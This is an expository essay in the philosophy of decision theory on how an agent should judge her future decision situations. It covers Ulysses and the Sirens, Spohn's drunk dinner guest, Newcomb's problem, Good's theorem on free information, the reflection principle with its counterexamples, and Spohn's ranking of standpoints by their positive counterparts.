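# How Agents Rank Their Own Future Decision Situations

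## What it means to call a later decision situation worse

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. An agent is anyone who can deliberate and act, usually a single person. Most plans involve more than one choice, and the agent may change between choices. She may learn or forget something, drink too much, or tire of what she used to like. So when she plans ahead, she needs to decide how far to trust her later choices, whether she can reasonably think she will be in a worse position to choose then than she is now, and, if so, what to do about it now. Philosophers and economists disagree about all of these questions, even in cases where nothing seems to be wrong with the later self.

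### Credence, utility and strategy

A decision situation consists of an agent's beliefs, her desires and the actions open to her at a given time. Together they determine what it is rational for her to do then.

Decision theorists assign numbers to beliefs and desires. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. A utility measures how desirable an outcome is to the agent, and theorists usually find it by asking about gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If she would be just as happy with Bangkok as with a lottery ticket that gives her a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance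 of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, comparing two people's utilities requires further assumptions. The same presumably applies to comparing one person's utilities at two times, if her desires have changed in between.

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

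EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

Here A is the act and S runs over the states the world might be in. The "if" is easy to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort either way, and that he therefore shouldn't study. His mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely. Suppose passing is worth 10 to him, failing 0, and the effort of studying −2, and his chance of passing is 0.9 if he studies and 0.4 if he doesn't. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4. The standard rule is to choose an act with the highest expected utility, so he should study. In other cases, the exact meaning of the "if" matters a great deal.

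A strategy is a plan for what to do in each situation that may arise. In chess, a complete strategy for White gives a move for every position that could come up. In *Strategic Rationality*, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thinks this definition is much too narrow. A player can respond to a position only if she knows about it, so her plan really ties her moves to her own future states of information, and other things about her can change too. Spohn therefore has a strategy assign actions to the agent's possible future decision situations, whatever brings them about, which makes the chess player a special case. Once a plan also covers forgetting, addiction, education and drinking, the planner has to ask which of her possible future situations she trusts.

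### Worse prospects and a worse standpoint

A later decision situation can be worse in two quite different ways, and one word covers both.

Suppose a patient waiting for a test result has a credence of 0.1 that she has a serious disease, and that life is worth 100 to her without it and 20 with it. Her expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. If the test comes back positive, it falls to 20. Her situation is then worse in the sense that her prospects are worse. But her standpoint has improved, because knowing the result makes her better placed to choose between two treatments or to decide whether she should still take a job abroad. A standpoint is the beliefs and desires of a decision situation, considered as a place from which to judge actions.

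Spohn has a similar case, in which an expensive diagnosis tells him that he is doomed. He points out that such news has a cost of its own, because he could have spent the rest of his life in a lighter mood without it. That cost lowers his prospects further and still leaves his standpoint the better informed one. (Spohn is less sure about some other unwanted information, such as what one would learn by reading a friend's diary. There he allows that one might treat the informed situation itself as the worse place to judge from.)

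Now take Spohn's dinner guest. Friends in the country have invited him, the wine will be good, and there is no public transport, so he must go by cab or in his own car. He knows what he will think at the end of the evening if his car is standing outside. A cab will seem expensive, and he would have to come back for the car the next day. The risk of a police check will seem to be zero and the risk of an accident no higher than usual. Spohn gives the guest's evaluations in numbers:

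| Course of action | Value as the drunk guest sees it | Value as the sober guest sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Cab both ways | −40 | −40 |
| Own car there, cab home | −30 | −30 |
| Own car both ways | −5 | −50 |

If the guest relied on his later evaluation, as he would on a better informed self's, he would compare −5 with −40 and take the car. Spohn thinks this is plainly wrong. The guest already knows that his later evaluation will be silly, so he should replace the drunken −5 with the sober −50, compare that with −40, and order the cab. When drunk, he will feel cheerful about his prospects, but he will be judging them from a worse standpoint.

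Spohn calls a situation superior when the agent now trusts its standpoint more than another situation's, and inferior when she trusts it less. He takes these judgements to be the agent's own assessments and does not claim that they state objective facts. In the dinner case, only the guest's beliefs go wrong. His desires stay the same all evening, so comparing his −5 with his −50 causes no problem, though it might if his desires had changed too.

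Worse standpoints raise most of the philosophical difficulty. The expected utility calculation already includes worse prospects, as low numbers weighted by their probability. But when an agent distrusts a standpoint, she has reason to doubt the numbers it yields, high or low, and the expected utility formula doesn't specify whose numbers to use.

### Ulysses and the ways of choosing over time

The stock example in this field is the story of Ulysses, whose desires change for the worse. On his way home to Ithaca he must pass the island of the Sirens, whose song makes sailors want to stay there forever. He would most like to sail past freely, hear the song and carry on home. His second choice is to get home tied to the mast, which is uncomfortable and rather humiliating, and his last is to remain on the island. He knows that once he hears the song he will want to stay.

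A naive chooser starts on whichever plan looks best now and assumes that he will follow it. Naive Ulysses sails unbound, intending to carry on home, and never leaves the island. A sophisticated chooser predicts his later choices and picks the best plan among those he will in fact follow. Sophisticated Ulysses sees that if he sails unbound he will stay on the island, so he has himself tied to the mast. He reasons by backward induction, working out his last choice first and then moving back to the present.

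Ulysses uses binding when he has himself tied up. He removes a later choice in advance so that his later self cannot depart from the plan. Binding goes further than changing incentives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a worker who keeps meaning to save for retirement and joins a scheme with a stiff penalty for withdrawing money. She can still withdraw it but has less reason to, whereas Ulysses can't do anything until his crew untie him.

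A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out even when a fresh evaluation would favour departing from it. A resolute Ulysses would sail past the Sirens unbound, listen, and go home. This example is only an illustration because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, resolute and sophisticated choice differ only under conditions that Ulysses does not meet, since the song changes his attitudes.

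If the dinner guest is naive, he drives out, planning to take a cab home for a total of −30, but ends up driving home drunk, which he values at −50 when sober. If he is sophisticated, he takes a cab both ways and gets −40. If he could be resolute, he would drive out, leave the car there, and get −30. The sophisticated guest loses ten points because he can't rely on himself, just as Ulysses loses his dignity. Some philosophers conclude that Ulysses chooses wisely at the start but is not fully rational over the whole voyage.

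Agents often cannot bind themselves to later choices. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) described such agents, whom standard decision theory leads into disaster one choice at a time. They held that if a decision rule leads to disaster only when agents cannot bind themselves, the disaster does not count against the rule. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) examines what this claim would imply for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting the claim.

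### Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma

Unlike Wine and Sirens, Newcomb's problem involves no obvious fault in the later self. Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent faces two boxes, a clear one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that she would one-box. The predictor is right 99 times in 100, and the agent knows all this.

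| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Before the prediction, when the agent can still ask what sort of person to be, it is far better to be a one-boxer. If a dollar counts as one unit of utility, a one-boxer can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000, while a two-boxer can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

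By the time she is in front of the boxes, the million is either there or not, and nothing she does will change that. Taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more whatever the prediction was. If the million is there, she gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it isn't, she gets $1,000 instead of nothing.

The two main schools of decision theory disagree here about how to read the "if" in the formula for expected utility. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should judge an act by the outcomes she should expect on the supposition that she does it, so she should take one box. Supposing that she takes only the opaque box, she should be 99 per cent confident that the million is in it, so the figures of $990,000 and $11,000 still hold when she is standing in front of the boxes. According to causal decision theory, she should judge an act by what it would bring about, so she should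 take both boxes. Her choice has no effect on whether the million is there, so whatever her credence p that it is, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

A causal decision theorist can accept the earlier calculation too, because before the prediction the agent's character can still influence what the predictor does. So the day before she chooses, the agent may want to be someone who will take one box, and then find on the day that she has every reason to take both. She has not been drinking or forgotten anything in the meantime, and she wants money as much as she did before. The two standpoints favour different acts, and it is not at all obvious that either is inferior.

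The prisoner's dilemma raises a related difficulty between two people. Each either cooperates or defects without knowing the other's move. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the game by this order of payoffs, from best to worst: lone defection, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and lone cooperation. Whatever the other player does, each does better by defecting, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. But if both act on this reasoning, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

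If the players are psychological twins, each also faces a Newcomb problem. Suppose a player is 99 per cent confident that her twin will do whatever she does. According to evidential decision theory, cooperating is worth 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 0 = 2.97 and defecting is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04, so she should cooperate. According to causal decision theory, she should defect, because her move has no influence on her twin's. A single round involves no later choices, but in repeated play each player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves, so what a player should do now depends on what both will find it rational to do later.

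### Four positions

There are four competing positions on later decision situations. The first is that learning makes them better. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on her decision, so she has reason to welcome the choice she will make once she is better informed. The second is Spohn's view that some future situations are inferior, and that the agent should evaluate what she will do in them from a better standpoint than the one she will then occupy. The third is that each later choice should be judged on its own. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory, it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is not rational. The fourth, held by David Gauthier and Edward McClennen among others according to the Encyclopedia's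 entry on dynamic choice, is that the earlier standpoint should govern. Someone who did well to adopt a plan may then be rationally required to carry it out, even when another action would by that time serve her better.

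## The view that learning makes the later situation better

According to the first position, if an agent learns something before a later choice and nothing else happens to her in the meantime, she has no reason to rank her later standpoint below her present one, and good reason to put off the choice. The main argument for this is Good's theorem about free information. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms traces the idea back through L. J. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

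### What free information is worth

An agent can accept or decline a bet that would win or lose her 10 units of utility, and her credence that it would win is 0.4. Accepting has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2, and declining has an expected utility of 0. If she has to choose now, she declines, so the offer is worth 0 to her.

Now suppose she can first find out, at no cost, whether the bet would win. She has a 0.4 chance of learning that it would, in which case she accepts and gets 10. Otherwise she declines and gets 0. The offer is now worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.

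A less reliable source can also help. Suppose a friend tells her "win" or "lose" and is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the bet would win or lose. The chance that he says "win" and the bet would win is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the chance that he says "win" and it would lose is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If she accepts only when he says "win", her expected gain is 0.32 × 10 − 0.12 × 10 = 2. If he were right only 55 per cent of the time, those chances would be 0.22 and 0.27, and she would decline whatever he said, so his advice would neither raise nor lower her expected gain.

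Good proved that this holds in general. His proof needs a rule for learning, which is conditionalization: an agent who learns E, and nothing more, makes her new credence in any proposition A equal to her old credence in A given E, which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). Let K run over the states the world might be in, e over the possible results of the observation, and A over the available acts. Then define

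g(e, A) = P(e) × Σ P(K given e) × U(A and K)

where the sum runs over the states K. This is the amount that the result e contributes to the expected utility of A. The proof has four steps.

1. If the agent chooses now, she has to pick one act for all results. The probability of each state K is the sum of P(e) × P(K given e) over all results, so the expected utility of an act A is Σ g(e, A), summed over the results. Choosing now is worth the largest of these sums.
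2. If she waits, she can pick the best act for each result separately. Waiting is worth the sum, over all results, of the largest g(e, A).
3. Let A* be the act she would choose now. For every result e, the largest g(e, A) is at least g(e, A*), because A* is still one of the acts she can choose.
4. Adding these up over all results, waiting is worth at least Σ g(e, A*), which is what choosing now is worth.

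The expectation of the maximum is therefore at least the maximum of the expectations. They are equal only if A* would still be one of the best acts after every result that has some chance of occurring. In the bet with perfect information, accepting contributes 4 if the result is "win" and −6 if it is "lose", while declining contributes 0 in both cases. Someone who chooses now must take both the 4 and the −6 or neither, but someone who waits can accept only if the result is "win" and so avoid the −6.

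Both sides of the inequality use the agent's present credences and utilities, so the theorem shows that she already prefers to have her better informed self choose. This is stronger than showing that her later self will approve of its own choices, which is true of almost any later self, including the drunk dinner guest.

Ramsey's manuscript contains a graphical version of the argument. Applied to the bet, the graph shows the expected utility of the agent's best act against her credence p that the bet would win. The curve is flat at 0 until p reaches 0.5, and then rises as 20p − 10. It is convex, so a straight line between two points on it never passes below it. The friend's advice will move her credence either up to about 0.73 or down to about 0.14. The straight line between those two points has a height of 2 at her present credence of 0.4, and this is the value of the advice. Ramsey considered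 this kind of evidence, which bears on a question without settling it.

### What the proof assumes

The view assumes that the information is free. If the perfect observation cost 5, the agent should do without it. The news itself can also make the agent worse off, as in Spohn's example of an unwelcome diagnosis.

The possible results must exclude each other, and one of them must occur. Otherwise the probabilities in step 1 need not add up to 1. (Evidence whose arrival depends on the facts, as in the puzzle of the three prisoners, can break this condition without the agent noticing.)

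Making the observation must also leave the world and the available acts unchanged. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it is dry and so uses it up.

The agent must also be certain that she will conditionalize on what she learns and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act. If either of them got perfect information about the bet, he would decline it when it would win and accept it when it would lose. His expected utility would be −6, so both of them should choose now.

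This assumption also rules out forgetting, because an agent who conditionalizes never loses a certainty. The proof uses a single utility function throughout, so it doesn't apply if her desires will change. It also uses Savage's version of expected utility, in which the probabilities of the states don't depend on the act. Evidential decision theorists reject that version and sometimes have to turn down free information.

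These assumptions are strong but standard. In the usual account of strategies, as Spohn describes it, an agent's later decision situations differ from her present one only because she has since acted or observed something and conditionalized on it. Such an agent never faces an inferior later situation.

Some of the assumptions can be dropped. A glimpse of a card in bad light might make someone 80 per cent confident that it is red without her learning any proposition for certain. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, under which the agent's credences in "red" and "not red" shift, but her credences in everything else, conditional on each of these, stay the same. Graves (1989) proved in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that free information still never has negative expected value for an agent who follows Jeffrey's rule.

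Skyrms then dropped the rule too. He showed that the agent needn't be able to describe what she might learn, or even expect to observe anything. She might just plan to think about the problem in the hope of an insight. The only requirement on her beliefs is that she regard the coming change as a legitimate way of learning, in a sense that the reflection principle makes precise.

### The reflection principle

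Bas van Fraassen proposed the principle in 1984. Let P₀ be the agent's present credences and P₁ her credences at some later time. Then, for any proposition A and any number p she might end up with,

P₀(A given that P₁(A) = p) = p

If an agent supposes that tomorrow she will be 70 per cent confident of rain, then on that supposition she should be 70 per cent confident of it today.

Usually she doesn't know what her later credence will be. But her present credence in A is always the average of her credences in A given each possible value of P₁(A), weighted by how likely she thinks each value is:

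P₀(A) = Σ P₀(P₁(A) = p) × P₀(A given that P₁(A) = p)

The last factor is p by the reflection principle, so her present credence in A is the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by their probabilities. With the friend's advice, this average is about 0.44 × 0.73 + 0.56 × 0.14 = 0.4, which is her present credence. She may well expect her credence to change, but she can't expect it to rise on average, because then it should already be higher.

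She can leave the decision to her later self because, whatever credence she ends up with, her later self will choose what her present self would have chosen for that case. Suppose she will be 73 per cent confident that the bet would win. On that supposition, she is 73 per cent confident of it now, so accepting looks as good to her now as it will then.

### A Dutch book and a drug

Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent regards as fair but that together lose her money whatever happens. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) gives a general method for constructing the bets, and a well-known counterexample shows how odd the result is.

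In 1991, David Christensen described an imaginary drug, LSQ, that makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose an agent thinks there is an even chance that someone will slip her LSQ, and that nothing else could make her so confident. The reflection principle requires her to be 99 per cent confident now that she can fly, on the supposition that she will be 99 per cent confident of it later. That is absurd, because taking the drug is no evidence that she can fly. Let her credence on that supposition be 1 per cent, which is a high estimate.

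A bookmaker can now offer her three bets:

- Today he pays her 1 cent for a promise to give him $1 if she can fly. The deal is off unless she takes the drug.
- Today they also bet on the drug itself at even odds. She wins 49 cents if she takes it and loses 49 cents if she doesn't.
- If she does take it, he sells her, for 99 cents, a promise to give her $1 if she can fly.

She thinks each bet is fair when she makes it. If she takes the drug, the two promises cancel out, leaving her with a loss of 98 cents, and the side bet gives her back 49. If she doesn't take it, she loses 49 cents on the side bet. She therefore loses 49 cents either way, although her only mistake, if it is one, is to admit that a drug might affect her judgement.

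Briggs collects other counterexamples. In one by William Talbott, also from 1991, someone is eating spaghetti for dinner. She expects to forget this eventually and to remember only that she has spaghetti about one evening in ten. Her later credence that she ate spaghetti tonight will therefore be 0.1, but with the plate in front of her she shouldn't lower her present credence to match. Frank Arntzenius's variation involves no forgetting. A traveller reaches Shangri-La by a mountain path, but she knows that if she had come by sea, the monks who escorted her would have replaced her memories with false ones of the mountains. When she arrives, she will be only 50 per cent confident that she came by the mountains, even though she can see on the path that she is in them.

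Patrick Maher's 1992 case involves a very persuasive magician named Persi. The agent is 90 per cent confident that Persi knows how a fair coin landed, but she also knows that once he has spoken to her, she will be certain that he does. She can see in advance that she will trust him too much, even though most of what he tells her will be true.

*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* reports that most philosophers find the reflection principle implausible because of cases like these. In his reply to the critics, van Fraassen (1995) remarked that most of their examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw a period in which he would not be functioning properly. He offered a new version of the principle that also covered vague opinions, and a new argument that didn't use Dutch books. As Briggs explains, this argument was meant to derive the principle from conditionalization. Jonathan Weisberg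 objected that it confuses the opinions an agent might really arrive at with the opinions she thinks she might arrive at. I take the difference to be that someone may conditionalize perfectly all her life and still suspect, on good evidence, that she won't tomorrow.

Her suspicion is enough to make her violate the reflection principle, and she must rely on her suspicions when she plans.

### Correcting for expected error

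Briggs repairs the principle in two stages. The first version, Qualified Reflection, applies only if the agent is certain that she will conditionalize and that her evidence will be true. Given some idealising assumptions, for instance that she knows her own present credences, it follows from the laws of probability. But hardly anyone is that certain about her future self, so Briggs adds a second version, Distorted Reflection:

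P₀(A given that P₁(A) = p) = p − D

Here D is how far the agent expects p to exceed the credence her evidence would support, supposing she ends up with p. In the drug case, D is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so her credence that she can fly stays at 0.01. In Persi's case, suppose he says the coin landed heads. There is a 90 per cent chance that he knows and a 5 per cent chance that he is guessing correctly, so the evidence supports a credence of 0.95. Her later self will have a credence of 1, so D is 0.05.

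Briggs still holds that an agent should sometimes adjust her credence now to match what she expects to believe later. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small university who believes she has made an important discovery, but who knows that scientists in her position usually come to doubt their discoveries within three months, with good reason. Briggs argues that if the scientist expects to respond correctly to true evidence that isn't misleading, she should lower her credence in her hypothesis now rather than wait for the contrary evidence to arrive.

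Distorted Reflection is true of anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability because, as Briggs's proof shows, D equals p minus the credence that the formula is meant to deliver. The formula can help with a calculation, as Bayes's theorem does, but it doesn't determine how much error the agent should expect, which she has to estimate from her present standpoint. This is a large concession, because the original principle was supposed to give the later standpoint authority over the present one.

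An agent who nearly satisfies the reflection principle may also have reason not to leave a decision to her later self, because even a small error can matter when the stakes are high. In Persi's case the error is 0.05. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that wins 1 if the coin landed heads and loses 50 if it didn't. After Persi has said "heads", the agent will be certain of winning and will accept. From her present standpoint, accepting in that case is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55.

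Briggs argues that the Dutch book reveals self-doubt rather than incoherence. If an agent's credences are incoherent, her bets lose money in every possible world, including worlds where she has different credences. The bets offered to the woman who fears LSQ lose money only in worlds where she has credences that would lead her to accept them. Self-doubt can be reasonable, so the Dutch book gives her no reason to trust the drug. *Diachronic Dutch Books* disputes this test's standard for coherence, but agrees that an agent can violate the reflection principle without being incoherent.

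Forgetting may require a different revision of the principle. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* discusses the proposal that the principle shouldn't apply when an agent expects to lose information. That may exclude too many cases, since a forgetful person can still judge evidence well. The spaghetti eater could ask what her later self would think if someone reminded her of tonight's dinner. Spohn (2023) adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable changes, in which the earlier credences guide the later ones.

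### Letting another standpoint decide

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) say that an agent defers to someone's opinions if, whatever decision she faces, she would rather have it made using those opinions than her own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney, and they call the condition Value. The other person may be an expert or the agent's later self.

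Value allows for a later self who is unsure of her own judgement, which the reflection principle does not. Suppose the agent now thinks two possibilities, a and b, are equally likely. If a is true, her later self will be 90 per cent confident of a. If b is true, her later self will be 80 per cent confident of b. She will also be unsure exactly how confident she ought to be, since otherwise she could work out which is true. If the agent now supposes that her later credence in a will be 0.9, she can infer that a is true, so her credence in a on that supposition is 1, not the 0.9 that the reflection principle requires. But if she has to bet on a or b, winning or losing 1, she should still wait, because her later self will win in both cases, while betting now has an expected utility of 0.

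A small change to the example shows that requiring one's present credence to match the average of one's possible later credences is too weak. Suppose that if a is true, her later self will be 80 per cent confident of b, and if b is true, her later self will be 80 per cent confident of a. The average of her possible later credences in a is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is her present credence. Yet her later self will always bet on the wrong one and lose 1.

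Dorst and colleagues proved that Value is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. This condition requires that, for any quantity X, such as the payoff of a bet, the agent's present estimate of X is at least t on the supposition that her later estimate will be at least t. Trusting her later self about whether individual propositions are true isn't enough. In one of their examples, which involves trust in an expert, an option pays 29, −3 or −13 in three possible states. The agent trusts the expert's credence in every proposition about those states, even given any other proposition. But the expert will certainly think the option worth taking, while the agent's own estimate of its payoff is −0.26.

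If the later self is certain to know her own credences, Total Trust about every question is equivalent to the reflection principle. So if an agent expects to know her own credences later but violates the principle, there is always some decision she would rather not leave to her later self.

The agent may still want to leave most other decisions to her later self. Suppose there are four equally likely possibilities, and it will rain in the first two. The later self will recognise the first and the fourth with certainty, but won't be able to tell the second from the third. In those two cases she will be 60 per cent confident of rain, when the agent now thinks she should be 50 per cent confident. Dorst and colleagues use this structure to show that an agent can value another's opinions about a question without satisfying the reflection principle about it.

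Suppose the agent is offered a bet that wins 8 if it rains and loses 10 if it doesn't. Accepting now has an expected utility of −1, so she would decline and get 0. Her later self, though overconfident, is a better judge of this bet, because she will accept it in the first three cases, for an expected utility of (8 + 8 − 10) ÷ 4 = 1.5.

The agent would do better than with either option if she could plan to accept only when her later self is certain of rain. She would then get 8 ÷ 4 = 2. *Local Trust* makes the same point about a weather forecaster called Alice. When Alice says there is a 75 per cent chance of rain, the best estimate is 70 per cent. Using her 75 per cent is better than ignoring her, but using 70 per cent is better still. So an agent who trusts her later self in this sense has reason to prefer her later choice to one made now, but she may also have reason to correct it.

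### The later situations that pass

The clearest case is a later self who wants the same things, has the same acts available, has conditionalized on true evidence and will choose the best act. The patient who waits for her test result before choosing a treatment passes for this reason, even if the result is bad. Someone who will think a problem through, or get a vague impression that she can't put into words, also passes if she satisfies the reflection principle. If she doesn't satisfy it, her later self can still pass for particular decisions, as in the case of the rain. Dorst and colleagues conjecture that Total Trust about a question is enough for leaving every decision about it to someone else, but they have proved only the converse.

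The drunk dinner guest fails, since he expects his estimate of the drive home to be far too high. The spaghetti eater also fails, at least for decisions that depend on what she had for dinner. The theorem doesn't settle whether Ulysses should trust himself, because the song will change what he wants, and comparing credences can't show which of two sets of desires should count.

Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor has already filled the boxes, and an agent who follows causal decision theory may look inside the opaque one before she chooses. Looking is free and harmless, but it is worth nothing to her because she will take both boxes whatever she sees. She has no reason to distrust her later self. But the theorem assumes that leaving a choice until later has no effect on the state of the world, so it doesn't cover the day before the prediction, when her disposition can still affect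 what the predictor does.

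## Spohn's ranking of future decision situations

Good's theorem is about an agent who learns something but doesn't otherwise change. People also forget things, get drunk, grow older and acquire new tastes, and they often know in advance that they will. In *Strategic Rationality* (1999), Spohn tries to cover all of these changes with a single rule for planning. He thinks an agent has to rank the situations she might end up in by how far she trusts the standpoint she would have in each, and that she can't evaluate a plan without this ranking.

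### Predicting the later choice

A decision situation in Spohn's theory has five components: the agent's present and later actions, the other events that matter to her, the decision situations she might be in at the next stage, her probabilities, and her utilities. Each later situation has the same five components, so the situations are nested, down to the last choice she is planning for. Her probabilities also cover the later situations. For example, the dinner guest can be 95 per cent confident that he will be drunk by midnight.

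On the standard method, an agent takes the expected utility that each later self will assign to its own best plan, and averages these utilities, weighted by her probability of reaching each situation. This works if the only change in her by then is that she has learned something. If the guest used this method, he would rely on the −5 he would assign when drunk. Spohn therefore separates predicting a later choice from evaluating it. The guest has to use the beliefs he will have when drunk to predict what he will do, but he should use his sober beliefs to evaluate it.

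The prediction has to satisfy the consistency constraint, which allows an agent to adopt only plans that her later selves will find it best to carry out. The guest can't plan to drive there and take a cab home, because by midnight he will prefer to drive. Spohn considers this constraint obligatory and beyond dispute. He assumes that later selves choose rationally given their own beliefs and preferences. Given what the drunk guest believes about accidents, driving home is his best option. In *A Rationalization of Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Spohn adds that if someone expects to behave irrationally at some point, she won't be in a genuine decision situation then and shouldn't treat that behaviour as a choice.

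The economist Robert Strotz introduced the constraint in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He studied people who give less weight to benefits further in the future. Suppose someone gives full weight to what she gets today and half weight to anything later. On Tuesday she will have to choose between 10 units of utility that day and 15 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 5 and 7.5 to her, so she wants to wait for the 15. On Tuesday they are worth 10 and 7.5, so she takes the 10.

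Strotz showed that people who discount the future avoid such reversals only if their discounting is exponential, meaning that each further day of delay reduces a benefit's weight by the same proportion. If she multiplied by 0.9 for each day of delay, the two options would be worth 9 and 12.15 on Monday and 10 and 13.5 on Tuesday, so on both days she would want to wait.

Strotz called his remedy consistent planning, a form of sophisticated choice in which the agent uses her present utilities to compare the plans she will in fact follow. If a friend offers on Monday to lock the 10 away until Wednesday, she should pay up to 2.5 for this, because she will then get an outcome worth 7.5 to her instead of 5. Strotz treated such precommitment as a separate strategy. Spohn regards it as a special case of consistent planning, since the agent is arranging to be in a situation where waiting will be her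 best option.

A consistent planner evaluates everything from her present standpoint. According to Spohn, Robert Pollak complained in 1968 that Strotz hadn't done this thoroughly enough, and based his own definition of the best sophisticated plan on such evaluation. Spohn objects that this procedure is right only if every change the agent expects is for the worse. Someone who expects her judgement to improve would be foolish to evaluate her later choices entirely from her present standpoint.

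### The positive counterpart

Spohn's ranking is a partial ordering. No situation is superior to itself, and if one situation is superior to a second and the second is superior to a third, then the first is superior to the third. Some pairs may be incomparable. Spohn doesn't define superiority in other terms, because he thinks people already have a good grasp of it from examples.

Spohn has the agent evaluate her later choices from the positive counterpart of each later situation, which is the situation she would have reached had she undergone the feasible changes for the better and none for the worse. She can't use the best standpoint she can imagine, because in it she might have achieved some unattainable moral ideal.

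If an agent's situation changes only for the worse, the positive counterpart of the later situation is her present one, so the dinner guest evaluates the drive home as he does when sober. If it changes only for the better, as when a patient gets a test result, the later situation is its own counterpart. If she could have improved her standpoint and didn't, the counterpart is the situation she could have been in.

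An agent can also change for the better and for the worse at once. One example is the overconfident later self who would accept a bet on rain in three cases out of four. Her positive counterpart has the same information without the overconfidence, and from that standpoint leaving the decision until later is worth 1.5. Her later selves would value it at 2.4 on average, because in the two doubtful cases they will be 60 per cent confident of rain when they should be 50 per cent. The agent should still wait, since declining now is worth 0, but she should expect to gain less from waiting than she will later think she has.

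This method depends on separating the improvement from the damage. Spohn mentions that good wine may make the guest a more pleasant and less restrained companion but also a worse judge of evidence. If the wine makes him pleasant by making him careless, there may be no feasible situation in which he has undergone only the improvement.

### The formula and the dinner guest

Often the agent might have reached more than one situation by improving her standpoint. If she passes up an observation, for example, she doesn't know what its result would have been. Spohn then averages the possible improved standpoints, weighting each by how likely the agent thinks it was.

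Suppose that an act a may lead to situations 1, 2 and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Let sᵢ be the strategy that she will find best in situation i. Had she undergone only the feasible favourable changes on the way there, she would have reached one of several situations ij, with probabilities pᵢⱼ. Her reevaluation of sᵢ is

EU′(sᵢ) = Σ pᵢⱼ × EUᵢⱼ(sᵢ)

where the sum runs over j, and the value of the act is

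EU(a) = Σ pᵢ × EU′(sᵢ)

where the sum runs over i. Of all the strategies that satisfy the consistency constraint, she should choose one with the highest value.

The consistency constraint leaves the dinner guest with two strategies, taking a cab both ways or driving his own car both ways, but doesn't rank them. To choose, he uses the values of his positive counterpart, the sober guest, who values the cab at −40 and the car at −50, so he should order a cab now. The table compares this rule with the others.

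| Rule | Values the guest compares | How he sets out | What he gets, as the sober guest sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best plan and assume he will follow it | −40, −30, −50 | Own car | −50 |
| Predict his later choice and adopt his later evaluation | −40, −5 | Own car | −50 |
| Predict his later choice and reevaluate it | −40, −50 | Cab | −40 |
| Pick the best plan and carry it out regardless | −40, −30, −50 | Own car | −30 |

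The guest who adopts his later evaluation predicts his own behaviour accurately but still drives home drunk. So foresight isn't enough, and he also has to decide which evaluation to use. Only the resolute guest does better than Spohn's guest, and he has to be able to act against the judgement he has at midnight. In 1999 Spohn tentatively suggested that his theory might accommodate resolute choice. Ten years later he accepted that resolute choice can be as reasonable as sophisticated choice, depending on the case.

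The rule agrees with Good's theorem when an agent only makes observations. Suppose she is offered free and perfect information about the bet that wins or loses 10. If she turns it down, the positive counterpart of her uninformed situation is a mixture of being certain that the bet would win, with weight 0.4, and being certain that it would lose, with weight 0.6. From that standpoint, accepting the bet is worth −2, as she already thought, so she should still get the information.

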